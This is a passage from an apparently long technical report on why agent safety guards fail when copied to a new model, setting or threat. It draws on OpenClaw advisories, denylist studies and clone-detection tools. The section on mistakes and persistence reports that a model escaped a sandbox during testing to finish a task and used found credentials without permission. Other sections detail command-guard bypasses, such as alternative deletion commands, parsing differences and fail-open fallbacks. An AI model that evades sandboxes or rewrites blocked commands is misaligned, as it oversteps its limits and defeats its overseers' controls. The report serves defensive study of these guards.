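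| Guard | How it decides | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules, applied to each action | 80.5% | 79.9% |
| Llama Guard | Trained classifier, reads the instruction | 40.0% | 40.3% |
| Llama Guard | Trained classifier, reads the plan | 44.4% | 48.3% |
| EMBGuard | Trained classifier, reads the instruction | 33.1% | 32.1% |
| EMBGuard | Trained classifier, reads the plan | 38.0% | 40.3% |
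| RoboGuard | Rules that a language model adapts to the scene | 82.1% | 92.7% |
| RoboSafe | Rules applied to each action with a language model's help | 7.2% | 22.5% |
| MADRA | Debate between language models about the instruction | 22.1% | 47.9% |

Results for the fixed rules and the classifiers hardly changed. The classifiers' results changed slightly more when they read the plan written by the robot's model than when they read the user's instruction. The three guards that need a general language model to reason about each case failed more often with DeepSeek-V3.2, and MADRA's failure rate more than doubled.

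Wang and colleagues suggest that MADRA is sensitive to the exact wording of the attacks, some of which adapt to the planner. This can't fully explain the result, because MADRA also failed about twice as often against attacks that add the same text for every planner. Another possible explanation is that the debating models changed along with the planner. RoboSafe's result may be partly due to it intervening less in general with DeepSeek-V3.2, where it wrongly stopped 74.9% of safe tasks, compared with 91.0% with GPT-4o.

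The guards ranked in the same order with both planners on an overall score that combined protection, false alarms and speed. A developer could therefore have chosen the same guard using either planner's results, but would have badly misjudged how much protection MADRA gives with the other planner.

AgentSpec's rules were stable but weak: they missed about four in five unsafe cases with either model. Their stability may be partly due to the setting. The simulated robots could perform only 17 kinds of action, whereas an agent with a shell can delete a file in many ways. A denylist of shell commands is deterministic too, but its catch rate can fall when a new model uses different commands.

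A guard catches about the same share of unsafe actions with any model if it catches every form of an action about equally well. If $c(f)$ has the same value $c$ for all forms, then $C_m = c$ for every model, because the shares add up to 1. Suppose a sandbox stops 95% of the unsafe deletions in the invented example, whether the agent uses a tool, a command or a script. Then 10 get through with model A and 2 or 3 with model B, so the more careful model is also the safer one. A limit set by the operating system comes closer to catching all forms equally than a list of text patterns does, because it acts on the deletion itself.

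Barbaste and colleagues found that between April and July 2026, rules about behaviour were moving from prompt text into configuration. If code enforces the setting, a rule depends less on how the model interprets it.

Better models may also make some guards unnecessary. Anthropic advises developers to retest their assumptions after each large gain in capability and to remove structure that no longer helps. That advice still includes user confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse. For agents that can move money, Anthropic supplies a prompt telling the model not to send payments itself, but warns that the prompt does not enforce this and that a person should approve each payment call. Removing a rule about code comments does little harm if it turns out to be a mistake, but before removing a deletion guard, a developer would need to know how often the new model proposes unsafe deletions,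 which a coding benchmark does not measure.

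## Whether a copied guard still works in a different setting

A guard can also stop working when the model stays the same but something around it changes, such as the shell, the operating system or the people who can send the agent messages. OpenClaw offers the best evidence of this, because it runs on laptops, on servers and in containers, takes instructions through fifteen messaging platforms, and has had hundreds of published flaws. Nearly all of this evidence concerns OpenClaw's own code, not copies of it. It shows which conditions the guards depended on, and any claim about where a copy would fail is an inference from that.

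### 470 security advisories

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) studied 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026, in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*. An advisory describes a security flaw and usually its fix. They assigned each advisory to one of ten parts of the system and marked at which of six attack stages each part could be exploited. For some flaws, they also compared the code before and after the fix. The table compares their first count, in February, with the full collection.

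| Part of OpenClaw | February | April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which connects the other parts | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Messaging adapters | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Command checks | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Passing of tool requests to tools | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Container | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plugins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Four other parts | 5 (2.6%) | 17 (3.6%) |
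| Total | 190 | 470 |

People were still finding new flaws in command checks, which accounted for 31 of the 280 later advisories. They fell from first place to third because the gateway and the adapters had more advisories, 165 between them.

The counts depend partly on where researchers chose to look and on which advisories the maintainers accept. The first 73 advisories came from a single coordinated audit. OpenClaw's founder writes on the project's blog that 1,309 advisories had been filed by April 30, of which the maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. The 470 advisories are probably published ones, so they are better evidence of what kinds of mistakes occurred than of how unsafe each part is.

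### Shells, operating systems and languages

Before OpenClaw runs a command on the user's machine, it can compare the command with an allowlist. It does this by analysing the command's text, so the guard works only if OpenClaw and the shell interpret that text in the same way. Between February 22 and 24, OpenClaw's developers fixed three separately reported flaws that Suwansathit and colleagues trace to this one weakness:

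- OpenClaw and the shell interpreted certain line breaks differently. OpenClaw now treats a command with such a break as one it cannot analyse.
- OpenClaw assumed that each program file does one job, but some files contain many tools, so a permanent approval could cover more than the user intended. OpenClaw now identifies the tool inside, or declines to save the approval.
- A list of forbidden options assumed that each option has one spelling, whereas many Linux tools accept shortened forms. OpenClaw now works out the full name first and rejects any option it doesn't recognise.

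A guard that assumes each tool has its own program file could easily break when someone copies it to a different setting. BusyBox, which packs many tools into one file, is unusual on desktop computers but standard in many small Linux containers. A developer who wrote and tested the guard on a Mac might never come across BusyBox, and the faulty assumption would matter only once somebody copied the guard into a container.

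File paths and network addresses cause similar trouble. macOS makes some system folders available under two names, so one of OpenClaw's lists of forbidden folders has to include both names. In eight of the February advisories, OpenClaw had checked whether a path stayed inside a permitted folder before following links. The two-line deletion guard has the same weakness. In seven others, a network check blocked an address written in one notation but not in another.

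A copied list can also change meaning when different code reads it. The openskynet project's *exec-approvals.md* closely follows OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* page but gives different matching rules. According to OpenClaw's page, an allowlist entry can be a program's bare name, such as `rg` for a search tool. In openskynet, such an entry has no effect, so the user gets an unnecessary prompt or refusal. An entry with no effect would be more serious in a denylist, because the command it was meant to block would run. openskynet also ignores case when matching, so on Linux, where file names are case-sensitive, one allowlist entry could permit two different programs. openskynet may have kept the rules of an earlier OpenClaw release.

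Programming languages apply text patterns in different ways. Python has one function that looks for a pattern anywhere in a text and another that looks only at the start, so a denylist can miss commands if a developer moves its patterns from the first function to the second. Go's standard library doesn't support some pattern features that Python and JavaScript support. This difference is easier to notice because Go normally reports an error and the developer has to rewrite the pattern.

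### Containers

OpenClaw can run an agent's commands in a container, but it originally passed the container's settings to Docker, the program that runs the container, without checking them. The isolation came entirely from Docker's defaults, and settings that shared sensitive folders or the host's network could undo it. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six. Most of the protection was new, so a developer who had copied the earlier container code would have very little of that protection.

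The new code also depends on the machine, because it includes a denylist of folders and control files that a container must not reach. The list suits typical Linux and macOS systems, but a copy on a machine that keeps its sensitive files elsewhere would need different entries.

Other guards rely on the container being isolated from the host. Hermes, for example, skips its dangerous-command check in a container but restores it when the container can reach a host folder. If a developer copied only the rule for skipping the check, the agent could damage a host folder the container can reach without any check.

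### The sender's identity

Each of OpenClaw's fifteen messaging adapters has its own code for checking a message's sender against an allowlist of people who may give the agent instructions. In 13 of the 35 February advisories on adapters, this code accepted a name that users could change, which does not establish who sent the message.

On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, every user has a permanent ID and a changeable display name, and OpenClaw's adapter accepted an allowlist match on either. OpenClaw's developers fixed this by removing the match on display names. The Telegram adapter needed a similar fix, plus a repair tool that replaces the usernames in existing allowlists with permanent numeric IDs. Without the tool, the fix would have locked out people who were supposed to have access. Anyone who copied the corrected adapter but not the tool would lock out their own users in the same way.

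Copying the tests along with the guard would not have revealed the mistake. The Telegram adapter had a test checking that a listed username gave access, and it passed. The developers have since reversed the test, so it now checks that a username does not give access.

OpenClaw is written in TypeScript, which helped with the Nextcloud fix. After the developers removed "name" from the possible kinds of match, the compiler would flag any code that still used it. Someone who had ported the adapter to Python would not get that warning unless they used a separate type checker.

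Suwansathit and colleagues overstate the case when they describe changeable names as the single recurring cause of the adapter flaws. Of the other 22 February advisories, ten were about failing to verify that a message came from the platform, and twelve were about leaked credentials or injected content. They give no such breakdown for the 84 advisories that followed.

### Duplication within one project

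The adapters' allowlist checks were written separately, in different code for the same purpose, so they are roughly Type 4 clones even if nobody copied any code. Because the adapters did not share a function for this check, correcting one left the others unchanged. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared function would have prevented all 13 flaws. This assumes that its author would have chosen the right field, but even if the author had chosen the wrong one, one correction would have repaired every adapter.

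OpenClaw had a similar problem with checking who may approve a command. NVD's *CVE-2026-28473*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how approvals sent as chat commands skipped a permission check that applied to the direct route. OpenClaw's developers fixed this in version 2026.2.2. According to OSV's *GHSA-98hh-7ghg-x6rq*, the Discord adapter then turned out to ignore its own list of approvers, which they fixed in version 2026.3.28. In late September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) reported a missing authorization check in the Slack adapter. The developers have also removed some duplication. According to the release notes for a March test version, OpenClaw dropped a second route for running shell commands on connected machines, so all of these commands now take the same route.

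The adapters belong to one project, with one group of maintainers and one public list of flaws. If a lesson from one adapter is slow to reach the others even there, it will probably spread even more slowly between projects, where nobody is responsible for both copies. However, an upstream fix may work unchanged in an exact copy, whereas each adapter needed its own fix.

Moving an allowlist to a different platform can also create a flaw that upstream never had. For example, a check that relies on a "username" field is sound where that field is permanent, but not once it is copied to a platform where the field can change. Upstream will have no fix to copy, because its own check works.

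Whether a copied guard works also depends on how many people use the agent. OpenClaw's founder says it is built for one trusted person per agent, and its documentation warns that command approvals do not separate one user's rights from another's. A developer who copied the approval code into an assistant shared by an office would have to add that separation.

### Several agents and several steps

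A safety rule in the prompt affects only the agents that receive it, and subagents may not. According to the notes for a test release in May, OpenClaw limited the files that a subagent reads by default to AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md. Subagents no longer receive files about the agent's identity, user or memory. This keeps private material away from subagents that don't need it, but if a developer had put a copied rule such as "never delete a client's files" in one of the excluded files, subagents would now work without it.

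Rules that refer to "the user" can also fail when agents exchange messages. OpenClaw stores messages from other agents in the same form as messages from people, because model providers' interfaces expect user and assistant turns to alternate. A model instructed to delete files only at the user's request therefore used to have no reliable way to distinguish a person's request from another agent's. OpenClaw's developers kept the format but added a record of each message's source, and the model's input now includes a short note when a message came from another session. A prompt rule copied from OpenClaw into another framework would lose that support unless the new framework marked messages in a similar way.

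Permissions can get lost between steps even when every rule is in place. In 2026, the security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw as part of a programme with OpenAI. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the programme, in which the company's engineers use AI models to find flaws in open-source software. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an automated summary of OpenClaw's own September report, gives a total of 24 confirmed flaws, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. OpenClaw's developers fixed all those that required action.

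In one recurring problem, permissions did not carry over correctly when an agent's request passed through several steps. In another, OpenClaw checked one thing and then used a different one. The auditors also found that a long-running agent must recheck its permissions as it works, so that it stops when somebody withdraws them. The summary does not break down the 24 flaws by group.

Two other flaws show that what is checked can differ from what is used. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62228* (2026) describes approvals that went wrong because the gateway and the machine that ran the command had different environments. According to GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026), the approval screen could shorten a very long command while OpenClaw kept the full one for execution, so people could approve a command they had not fully seen.

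OpenClaw has code to close much of this gap. It stores the exact command, folder and session with each approval and rejects the run if any of them changes. When the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to tie the approval to that script's contents. Someone who copied only the approval prompt would not get the code that ties a user's approval to the right command.

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) examine 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw. They similarly conclude that failures tend to arise where outside content, tools and deployment settings meet without clear limits on what to trust. They did not test the reports, which therefore support this pattern but do not confirm any particular flaw.

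### An approval rule with nobody to answer

Suppose that an interactive coding agent must show its user any deletion outside the project folder and wait for a yes. A developer copies this rule into a service that clears old build files at 2 a.m. One night, the agent proposes to delete a shared cache outside the project, and nobody answers. The rule does not cover this case, so the outcome depends on the program's default:

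- If the service waits, it deletes nothing but leaves the job unfinished. This happened to a user of Google's Antigravity, jld, in *Scheduled Tasks waiting on approvals... in the middle of the night!*, who woke to find that scheduled tasks had been waiting for permission. A late yes carries its own risk, because a colleague may have put something in the cache since the agent asked.
- If the service refuses, the cache survives and the agent can carry on with the rest. The same refusal may recur every night, though, and the developer may eventually loosen the rule to get the job done.
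- If the service consults an allowlist, the result depends on when it asks. A program that asks only about commands missing from the list will find the deletion missing again and refuse it. A program that asks about every command may find an entry that somebody saved while watching the agent work, and allow the deletion.
- If the service allows the action, it deletes the cache. The guard then offers no protection during exactly the hours when nobody is watching.

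OpenClaw lets its users choose any of these outcomes except waiting, and its defaults have changed. In January, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) listed refusal as the default when the approval screen was unavailable. By April, *Exec approvals* described running without prompts as the default on the host machine, with the fallback set to allow. A May version gave both defaults on the same page. The June version no longer described running without prompts as the default, and specified that OpenClaw refuses if the fallback setting is missing. A developer who copied the settings without the fallback line could therefore get different behaviour from different releases. So could users of NemoClaw, which inherits OpenClaw's permission mechanisms.

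A fallback can also override a stricter rule. OpenClaw can be set to require a person's approval for code typed directly into a command. GitLab's *GHSA-q2gc-xjqw-qp89* (2026) reported that when the approval request timed out, the fallback could let such code run anyway. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.8* rates the flaw as high severity and classifies it as "failing open", meaning the guard permits the action when something goes wrong.

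A second model can answer some requests at night, but a default is still needed. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes an optional mode in which a reviewer model may approve a single low-risk command. Anything doubtful goes to a person, and if no person can answer, OpenClaw uses the configured fallback. This could still happen with the cache deletion.

In the nightly service, the guard should probably refuse at once and report the reason, as Joshi recommends. If the service needs to clear the cache, the developer can give permission in advance for the cache folder only.

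### Guards that travel well

Guards enforced by the operating system are the best candidates for copying because they depend least on the shell, the programming language or the number of agents. Toyoda and colleagues found that a control can check only the actions that pass the point where it sits, so the position of these guards still matters.

Isolation also works only if someone turns it on. OpenClaw 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code that was off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Register.

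The operating system also has to support the guard. Linux and macOS use different confinement mechanisms, so a developer can copy the intended limits but has to express them again for each system. Support may also differ between versions of Linux. Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane, which enforces rules inside the kernel, and could load it on one kernel version but not on two others. A service that kept running after such a failure would be running without that guard.

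Stronger isolation has limits too. Trail of Bits warns that developers can no longer assume a virtual machine will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. A messaging agent also still needs a sound identity check, because a sandbox cannot verify that the person requesting an action is allowed to request it.

Some guards in ordinary code can still work fairly well in a different setting if they avoid guesswork. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest running approved programs directly, with their arguments listed separately, instead of passing a line of text to a shell. The guard then doesn't depend on how each shell would parse the line, although it must still account for what the program does with its arguments. Allowlists based on permanent IDs also work on many platforms, if the developer checks which field is permanent on each one.

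## Whether a copied guard still fits the threat

Even with the same model and setting as upstream, a copied guard can fail if its new users expect it to stop something its author didn't design it for. The author's intent is rarely clear from the code. For example, a list of forbidden commands looks the same whether its author wanted to catch mistakes or keep out attackers.

### Mistakes, hostile text and persistence

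An agent can do harm because its model makes an honest mistake. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that treats a shared resource as one used only for testing.

It can also do harm because of prompt injection. The model then works towards the attacker's goal instead of the user's.

A model may also persist with a task after something has blocked it, even when nobody intends harm. gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises AI engineering posts, describes what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, such as finding a credential and using it without permission. gu-log's *How Anthropic Contains Claude* (2026) reports that Claude has escaped a sandbox during testing to finish a task. gu-log adds that as models improve, they make fewer mistakes but get better at finding actions the rules failed to forbid. In principle, a model could also persist with a harmful goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote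 in spring 2026 that it did not see this in practice.

How well a guard works can depend heavily on where the harm comes from. For example, the invented deletion guard in the comparison of models A and B caught 99% of unsafe deletions made with the deletion tool, 90% of those typed as shell commands and 10% of those written as scripts.

- A model that makes a mistake is not trying to avoid the guard, so it deletes files in its usual way. With model A's habits, the guard catches 93.2% of the unsafe deletions.
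- An attacker who controls the model's commands can choose the form that the guard handles worst, and can read an open-source guard to find out which that is. The catch rate falls to $\min_f c(f)$, which is 10%.
- A persistent model tries another form after each refusal. If it is willing to try all three, the guard stops it only by catching every one. Treating the three attempts as independent, the chance of that is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.10, or about 9%.

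The guard and the model are the same in all three cases. A developer who copies this guard because it has worked well for months has probably seen it catch mistakes, but that is little evidence of how well it handles the other two dangers.

### Command lists tested against an attacker

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026), a large study of real denylists, measures them only against attackers. Chen and Lin collected 1,709 command denylists from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, and worked out which of seven file operations, such as reading, copying or deleting, each list was meant to block. They then had a language model propose other commands with the same effect, and ran each one in a sandbox to confirm that it worked. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that blocked one command for it failed to block at least one other.

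Chen and Lin assume an attacker who knows the list and can dictate the agent's commands. Such an attacker needs only one gap, so they conclude that an incomplete list gives no effective protection. If the guard is meant to catch the model's own mistakes, a gap matters only if the model happens to use the missing command.

Their results are somewhat reassuring on that point. For most of the seven operations, the lists were more likely to miss little-used commands, which a model presumably writes less often by mistake. The exception was deletion, the operation that the most lists are meant to block, where a command's popularity made almost no difference.

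The study also relies on a guess about what each list is for. It counts a list as meant to block an operation if the list blocks even one command that performs it. Someone who blocked a single well-known deletion command after an accident would therefore count as having tried to block all deletion and failed. The findings are strong evidence that these lists would not stop an attacker, but weaker evidence that they fail to do what their developers intended.

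Adding commands to a copied list is not a practical way to make it stop attackers. On one standard Debian Linux system, closing the known gaps would take 54 more commands on average for deletion and 217 for reading. Many of the missing commands have everyday uses, so blocking them would interfere with ordinary work.

### What projects say their guards are for

Some developers say their command lists are not meant to stop attackers. When Google's developers let Gemini CLI users exclude particular shell commands, they warned in *feat: allow command-specific restrictions for ShellTool* that this was "not a security mechanism" and recommended listing the permitted commands instead. Gemini CLI now lets users and administrators write rules that allow a command, deny it or require confirmation, but the first example in its *Policy engine* documentation still denies a deletion command by matching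 the start of its text.

Both lists had gaps, but only those in PicoClaw's denylist were publicly recorded as a vulnerability, with a CVE.

A personal blog post, spitfirecowboy's *the receipt was lying*, reports that Anthropic documents Claude Code's deny rules as a convenience and not a security boundary. The writer accepts that position but argues that users don't know about the distinction. The complaint is plausible, but the post is a weak source for what Anthropic's documentation contains. Doyle (2025), in *Cursor's Denylist Exposes the Risks of Agentic AI*, describes a similar problem in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor offered a denylist to keep its auto-run mode safe, and users could reasonably expect that the agent would never run a listed command, but the list did not reliably prevent it.

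Other lists serve purposes unrelated to safety. The coding agent SWE-agent blocks interactive programs because they would leave the agent hanging. Adversa AI's *GuardFall* praises SWE-agent's developers for documenting this, but warns that teams can mistake such a list for a security filter. Copying the list without its documentation would make that mistake easy.

OpenClaw's maintainers treat their allowlist, approvals and sandbox as boundaries, and many of the project's hundreds of advisories concern ways to bypass them. But a written threat model does not prove that the guards enforce it. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw in its default configuration, and all 16 succeeded at least once in three attempts. They also found clear gaps between the documented security plans and the code. When they repeated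 the attacks with GPT-5.5 in place of an open-weight Qwen model, without adapting the prompts, only five worked. The guards had not changed, so OpenClaw's users were relying on the model for much of their protection.

Users may depend on a denylist more than its developers intended, whatever the documentation says. Chen and Lin call denylists the "load-bearing" part of command checks, because users approve 93% of the requests that reach them. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But if users approve nearly everything, a denylist that its developers regard as a convenience may be the last check that can stop a harmful command from reaching the shell.

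Developers can also change what they use a guard for. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to judge risky actions so that users see fewer approval prompts. Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, but expected it to block harmful actions from any cause. According to figures collected by samsen-knowledge, a site of technical notes, the classifier missed 17% of overeager actions and 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data out. The two tests used different kinds of examples, so they do not show that the classifier handles attackers better. A developer copying it would still need to know which figure applied to the danger they had in mind.

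In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on most Claude Code plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". By then, Anthropic was relying on auto mode to protect against attackers as well as mistakes. Anyone who had copied the earlier design could not assume that Wu's claim applied to their copy.

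### A vulnerability in one project, expected behaviour in another

NanoClaw is a small open-source assistant that runs each agent in a separate container. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), Spira, Cohen and colleagues showed that NanoClaw and several other agents could install an attacker's skill in place of the one their user had asked for. NanoClaw's developers replied in May that the findings "do not constitute a vulnerability within NanoClaw's design". Their threat model assumes that anyone who gains control of an agent can take all the data that agent can access. The container is meant to protect the host and the other agents, and in the researchers' test the harm stayed inside it.

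Other developers responded differently to the same research. OpenClaw's maintainers closed the report as out of scope because a trusted user had installed the skill, but added that bypassing an allowlist, approval or sandbox would be in scope. Cursor's developers exclude such attacks from their reward programme, and Cline's promised to consider warnings or guardrails. Google filed a bug without committing to a fix. The developers of ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills, came closest to accepting the report. They agreed there was a supply-chain risk and were considering several changes, such as reserving the names most open to abuse.

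nanobot is a better example of a project that accepted a comparable failure as a vulnerability. After receiving reports of commands getting past its guard, its maintainers fixed the flaw. Those reports differed from the one NanoClaw received, but in both projects an agent under an attacker's influence could run a harmful command. nanobot's maintainers expected the guard to stop that command, while NanoClaw's expect the container to limit the damage.

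NanoClaw's position is consistent, but it leaves users with risks. Its *Security model* assumes that prompt injection will eventually succeed and lists what a compromised agent can still do: send messages to its usual contacts, destroy its own workspace, use the credentials it has been granted and plant instructions in its memory. A setting that blocks direct internet access is off by default. TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* (2026) makes a similar point about NemoClaw, whose sandboxed agent can still access sensitive files and keys.

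This design makes NanoClaw's smaller guards risky to copy on their own. One is an allowlist of the host folders that a container may reach. Cohen (2026), NanoClaw's founder, explains in *Don't trust AI agents* that the allowlist exists to stop users from exposing a folder by accident, not to stop an agent from breaking out. Cohen also argues that permission checks and allowlists are not enough against a malicious agent. A developer who copied the allowlist to an agent without containers would still have a check against users' mistakes, but nothing to contain a hostile agent.

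At least one fork has changed the whole program in this way. Container isolation is the primary boundary in NanoClaw's upstream security policy. The developer bjan maintains a fork that runs agents directly on the host, with restrictions on each group's tools as the primary boundary. The fork's policy states this, so its users can at least see what they are relying on.

The fork could still miss warnings it needs. If someone reports a harmful command whose effects stay inside upstream's container, upstream's developers can reasonably reply that the design worked. They will publish no advisory or fix, even though the same command could damage the host when run in the fork.

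### When many guards miss the same thing

Adversa AI reported in June 2026 that ten of eleven popular open-source agents shared a class of weakness in how they guard shell commands. Copying is not needed to explain this result, because some of the ten had no command guard at all and the rest failed in several different ways.

Copying affects how failures coincide. Suppose ten frameworks each have a guard that misses a given harmful input with probability 0.1. In one case, ten developers wrote their guards independently, and in the other, all ten frameworks use the same guard.

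| | Ten independent guards | Ten identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion | One in ten |

The average is the same, and identical copies are less likely to produce any failure at all. But when one copy fails, the other nine fail with it. Partial copying falls in between. If five frameworks share a guard and the other five wrote their own, the chance that all six separate guards fail, and with them all ten frameworks, is one in a million.

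Real guards are unlikely to be fully independent even when nobody has copied anything. In Chen and Lin's data, the median command that could perform several of the seven operations got past 664 of the 1,709 denylists, so hundreds of lists have the same gaps. Some authors may have copied one another's lists, while others may have forgotten the same commands. Chen and Lin do not separate the two.

The calculation also assumes that harmful inputs arrive at random, which is more realistic for mistakes than for attacks. An attacker who finds one input that a shared guard misses can use it against all ten frameworks. If the guards were independent, the attacker would have to search for a gap in each one.

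A good argument for sharing a guard is that it gets more scrutiny. Suppose this lowers its chance of missing the input from 0.1 to 0.02. The expected number of failures across the ten frameworks then falls from 1 to 0.2, and anyone who uses just one of them is five times less likely to be harmed. The chance that all ten fail is still 0.02, far higher than with independent guards. Someone choosing a guard for one product could sensibly prefer the shared one, even though a simultaneous failure becomes more likely when many frameworks use it.

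A shared guard also needs only one fix, if that fix reaches every copy. If fixes reach 47% to 84% of copied guards, the range He and colleagues found for vulnerable files in general, about two to five of the ten frameworks would still have the gap after upstream had closed it. Once the fix is public, attackers can also use it to find the gap in unpatched copies.

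## Finding copies and recording their origin

Suppose the upstream project corrects the two-line deletion guard, which wrongly treats a folder called `project-old` as part of `project`. Someone then has to find the copies that still contain the mistake. If the people who copied the guard recorded where it came from, that person can look up the copies. Most did not, so the only option is usually to search for similar code, which works badly for code this short.

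### From exact hashes to syntax trees

Searching for exact copies takes the least computation. It compares hashes, the content fingerprints that He and colleagues used to trace copied files. They suggest a scanner that compares the hashes of a project's files with those of files known to contain a published vulnerability. The scanner would be fast and give almost no false matches, but it would miss edited copies and code pasted into other files.

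Token overlap tolerates some editing, but the Jaccard score that Kim and colleagues calculated for whole repositories can mislead when the code is short. Take two invented denylists and count each pattern as one token:

- First list: `rm -rf`, `mkfs`, `dd`, `shutdown`, `reboot`
- Second list: `rm -rf`, `mkfs`, `shutdown`, `reboot`, `sudo`

They share four patterns out of six, so the score is 4/6, or 67%. Two developers could easily have written them independently.

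A copied list can score much lower. If PicoClaw's later list of 31 patterns kept the eight it probably began with, the two versions score 8/31, or 26%. A search that returned only scores above 50% would miss this copy but include the coincidental match. Scores are more reliable for long files, because hundreds of tokens rarely match by chance and a few additions hardly change the score.

Token overlap also ignores order. *VUDDY*, by Kim, Woo and colleagues, describes a Linux kernel flaw that developers fixed by only reordering statements, so the faulty and corrected versions contain the same tokens.

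Fuzzy hashes, such as those ssdeep calculates piece by piece, take order into account, so they are less reliable when whole sections have been moved. *SkillTrace* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ssdeep and token overlap on altered agent skills. ssdeep detected 77% of the restructured copies, while token overlap detected all of them. A short guard also has a short fingerprint, so one edit changes a larger share of it.

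A syntax tree represents the structure of code and ignores its layout. The tree for the deletion guard has an `if` at the top, with a condition and an action below it. Comparing trees can find copies in which someone has renamed things, but it may not reveal whether a copy is faulty. Here is a corrected version of the guard:

```python
if not target.is_relative_to(project):
    raise Blocked("outside the project folder")
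```

This compares whole folder names, provided `target` is a Python path object, not plain text. Only the method name has changed, so the tree has the same shape. Each version has 12 distinct tokens and they share 11, so the Jaccard score is 11/13, or 85%.

Suppose someone copied the faulty version, renamed `target`, `project` and `Blocked`, and reworded the message. This copy shares only 8 of 16 tokens with the faulty original, a score of 50%. A search for code resembling the faulty guard would therefore rank the corrected guard above this copy, which still has the fault.

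### Searching for the faulty version

VUDDY is designed to find vulnerable functions and leave out patched ones. It takes a function as it was before a security fix and replaces the names of its parameters, variables, data types and called functions with placeholders. It then removes comments and spacing, and stores the length and hash of the result. It does the same to every function in the project being searched and reports those with a matching length and hash. A patched function normally has a different hash, so VUDDY does not report it.

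Kim, Woo and colleagues collected 5,664 vulnerable functions from public fixes and found 133,812 matches in 25,253 C and C++ projects, taking about one second per project.

VUDDY's rules would not work well on the deletion guard, even if adapted to Python. They would replace `startswith` and `is_relative_to` with the same placeholder, so the faulty and corrected versions would have the same fingerprint. A faulty copy with a reworded error message would have a different fingerprint, because VUDDY keeps the text of messages. VUDDY would also miss the two lines if someone pasted them into a longer function.

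VUDDY ignores functions shorter than 50 characters after this processing, and its database leaves out single-line functions because they cause false matches. Kim, Woo and colleagues reason that short functions are rarely vulnerable on their own. This is a poor assumption for guards because one wrong comparison can remove the protection.

Later tools focus on the lines that a fix changed. *MVP* extracts those lines and the statements connected to them, and compares the vulnerable and fixed versions to tell patched copies from unpatched ones. *FIRE* narrows the search with token overlap and syntax trees, then compares how data moves through the remaining functions. *VulCoCo* (2025) retrieves similar functions and uses a language model to check whether each still contains the flaw.

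*Recurring Vulnerability Detection* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared five of these tools on 4,569 recurring vulnerabilities in popular C and C++ projects. Precision is the share of a tool's reports that were correct, and recall is the share of the vulnerabilities it found.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | Recall, exact copies | Recall, renamed copies | Recall, edited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
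| VUDDY | 70% | 47% | 85% | 66% | 28% |
| MVP | 65% | 46% | 52% | 35% | 44% |
| MOVERY | 45% | 66% | 74% | 57% | 64% |
| V1scan | 75% | 39% | 67% | 38% | 26% |
| FIRE | 66% | 52% | 61% | 48% | 48% |

Edited copies made up 63% of the total, so the last column matters most. VUDDY's 28% overstates its ability to find them. It found none of the 1,421 edited copies whose fix had changed only one function. The edited copies it did find had fixes that changed several functions, and a match with any one of those functions counted.

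Cao and colleagues then built their own tool, AntMan, which also follows calls between functions. It reached 84% precision and 85% recall, but they designed it after studying the other tools' mistakes on the same data. FIRE's developers reported 90% precision and found 298 of 385 vulnerabilities (77%) in their own test, well above FIRE's results on Cao and colleagues' data. AntMan might similarly do worse on someone else's data.

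The recall figures for the five tools in the table are probably too high, because the data omits any vulnerability that all five missed in every version of a project. Only 592 of the 4,569 cases were in a different project from the original, and the rest were in other versions of the same project. No comparable test seems to exist for guards, or for Python and TypeScript, which many agent frameworks use.

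Even within one project, these tools can miss repeats of the same mistake. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) examined vulnerabilities that needed several patches because similar faulty code existed in several places. Given the first patch, two detection tools struggled to find the remaining places. OpenClaw's messaging adapters are a similar case because their developers wrote each identity check separately. Testing a deletion guard with a path in `project-old` would expose the fault however the code was written, but someone has to find the guard first.

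### Clones among agent skills

Skills mix code with prose, so a detector built for source code can analyze only part of each one. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillReuse, a detector that separates each SKILL.md file into metadata, prose and code. It compares each part of two skills separately, giving more weight to rare words, and also compares their full text and layout. A statistical model combines the results into a probability that the two skills are clones.

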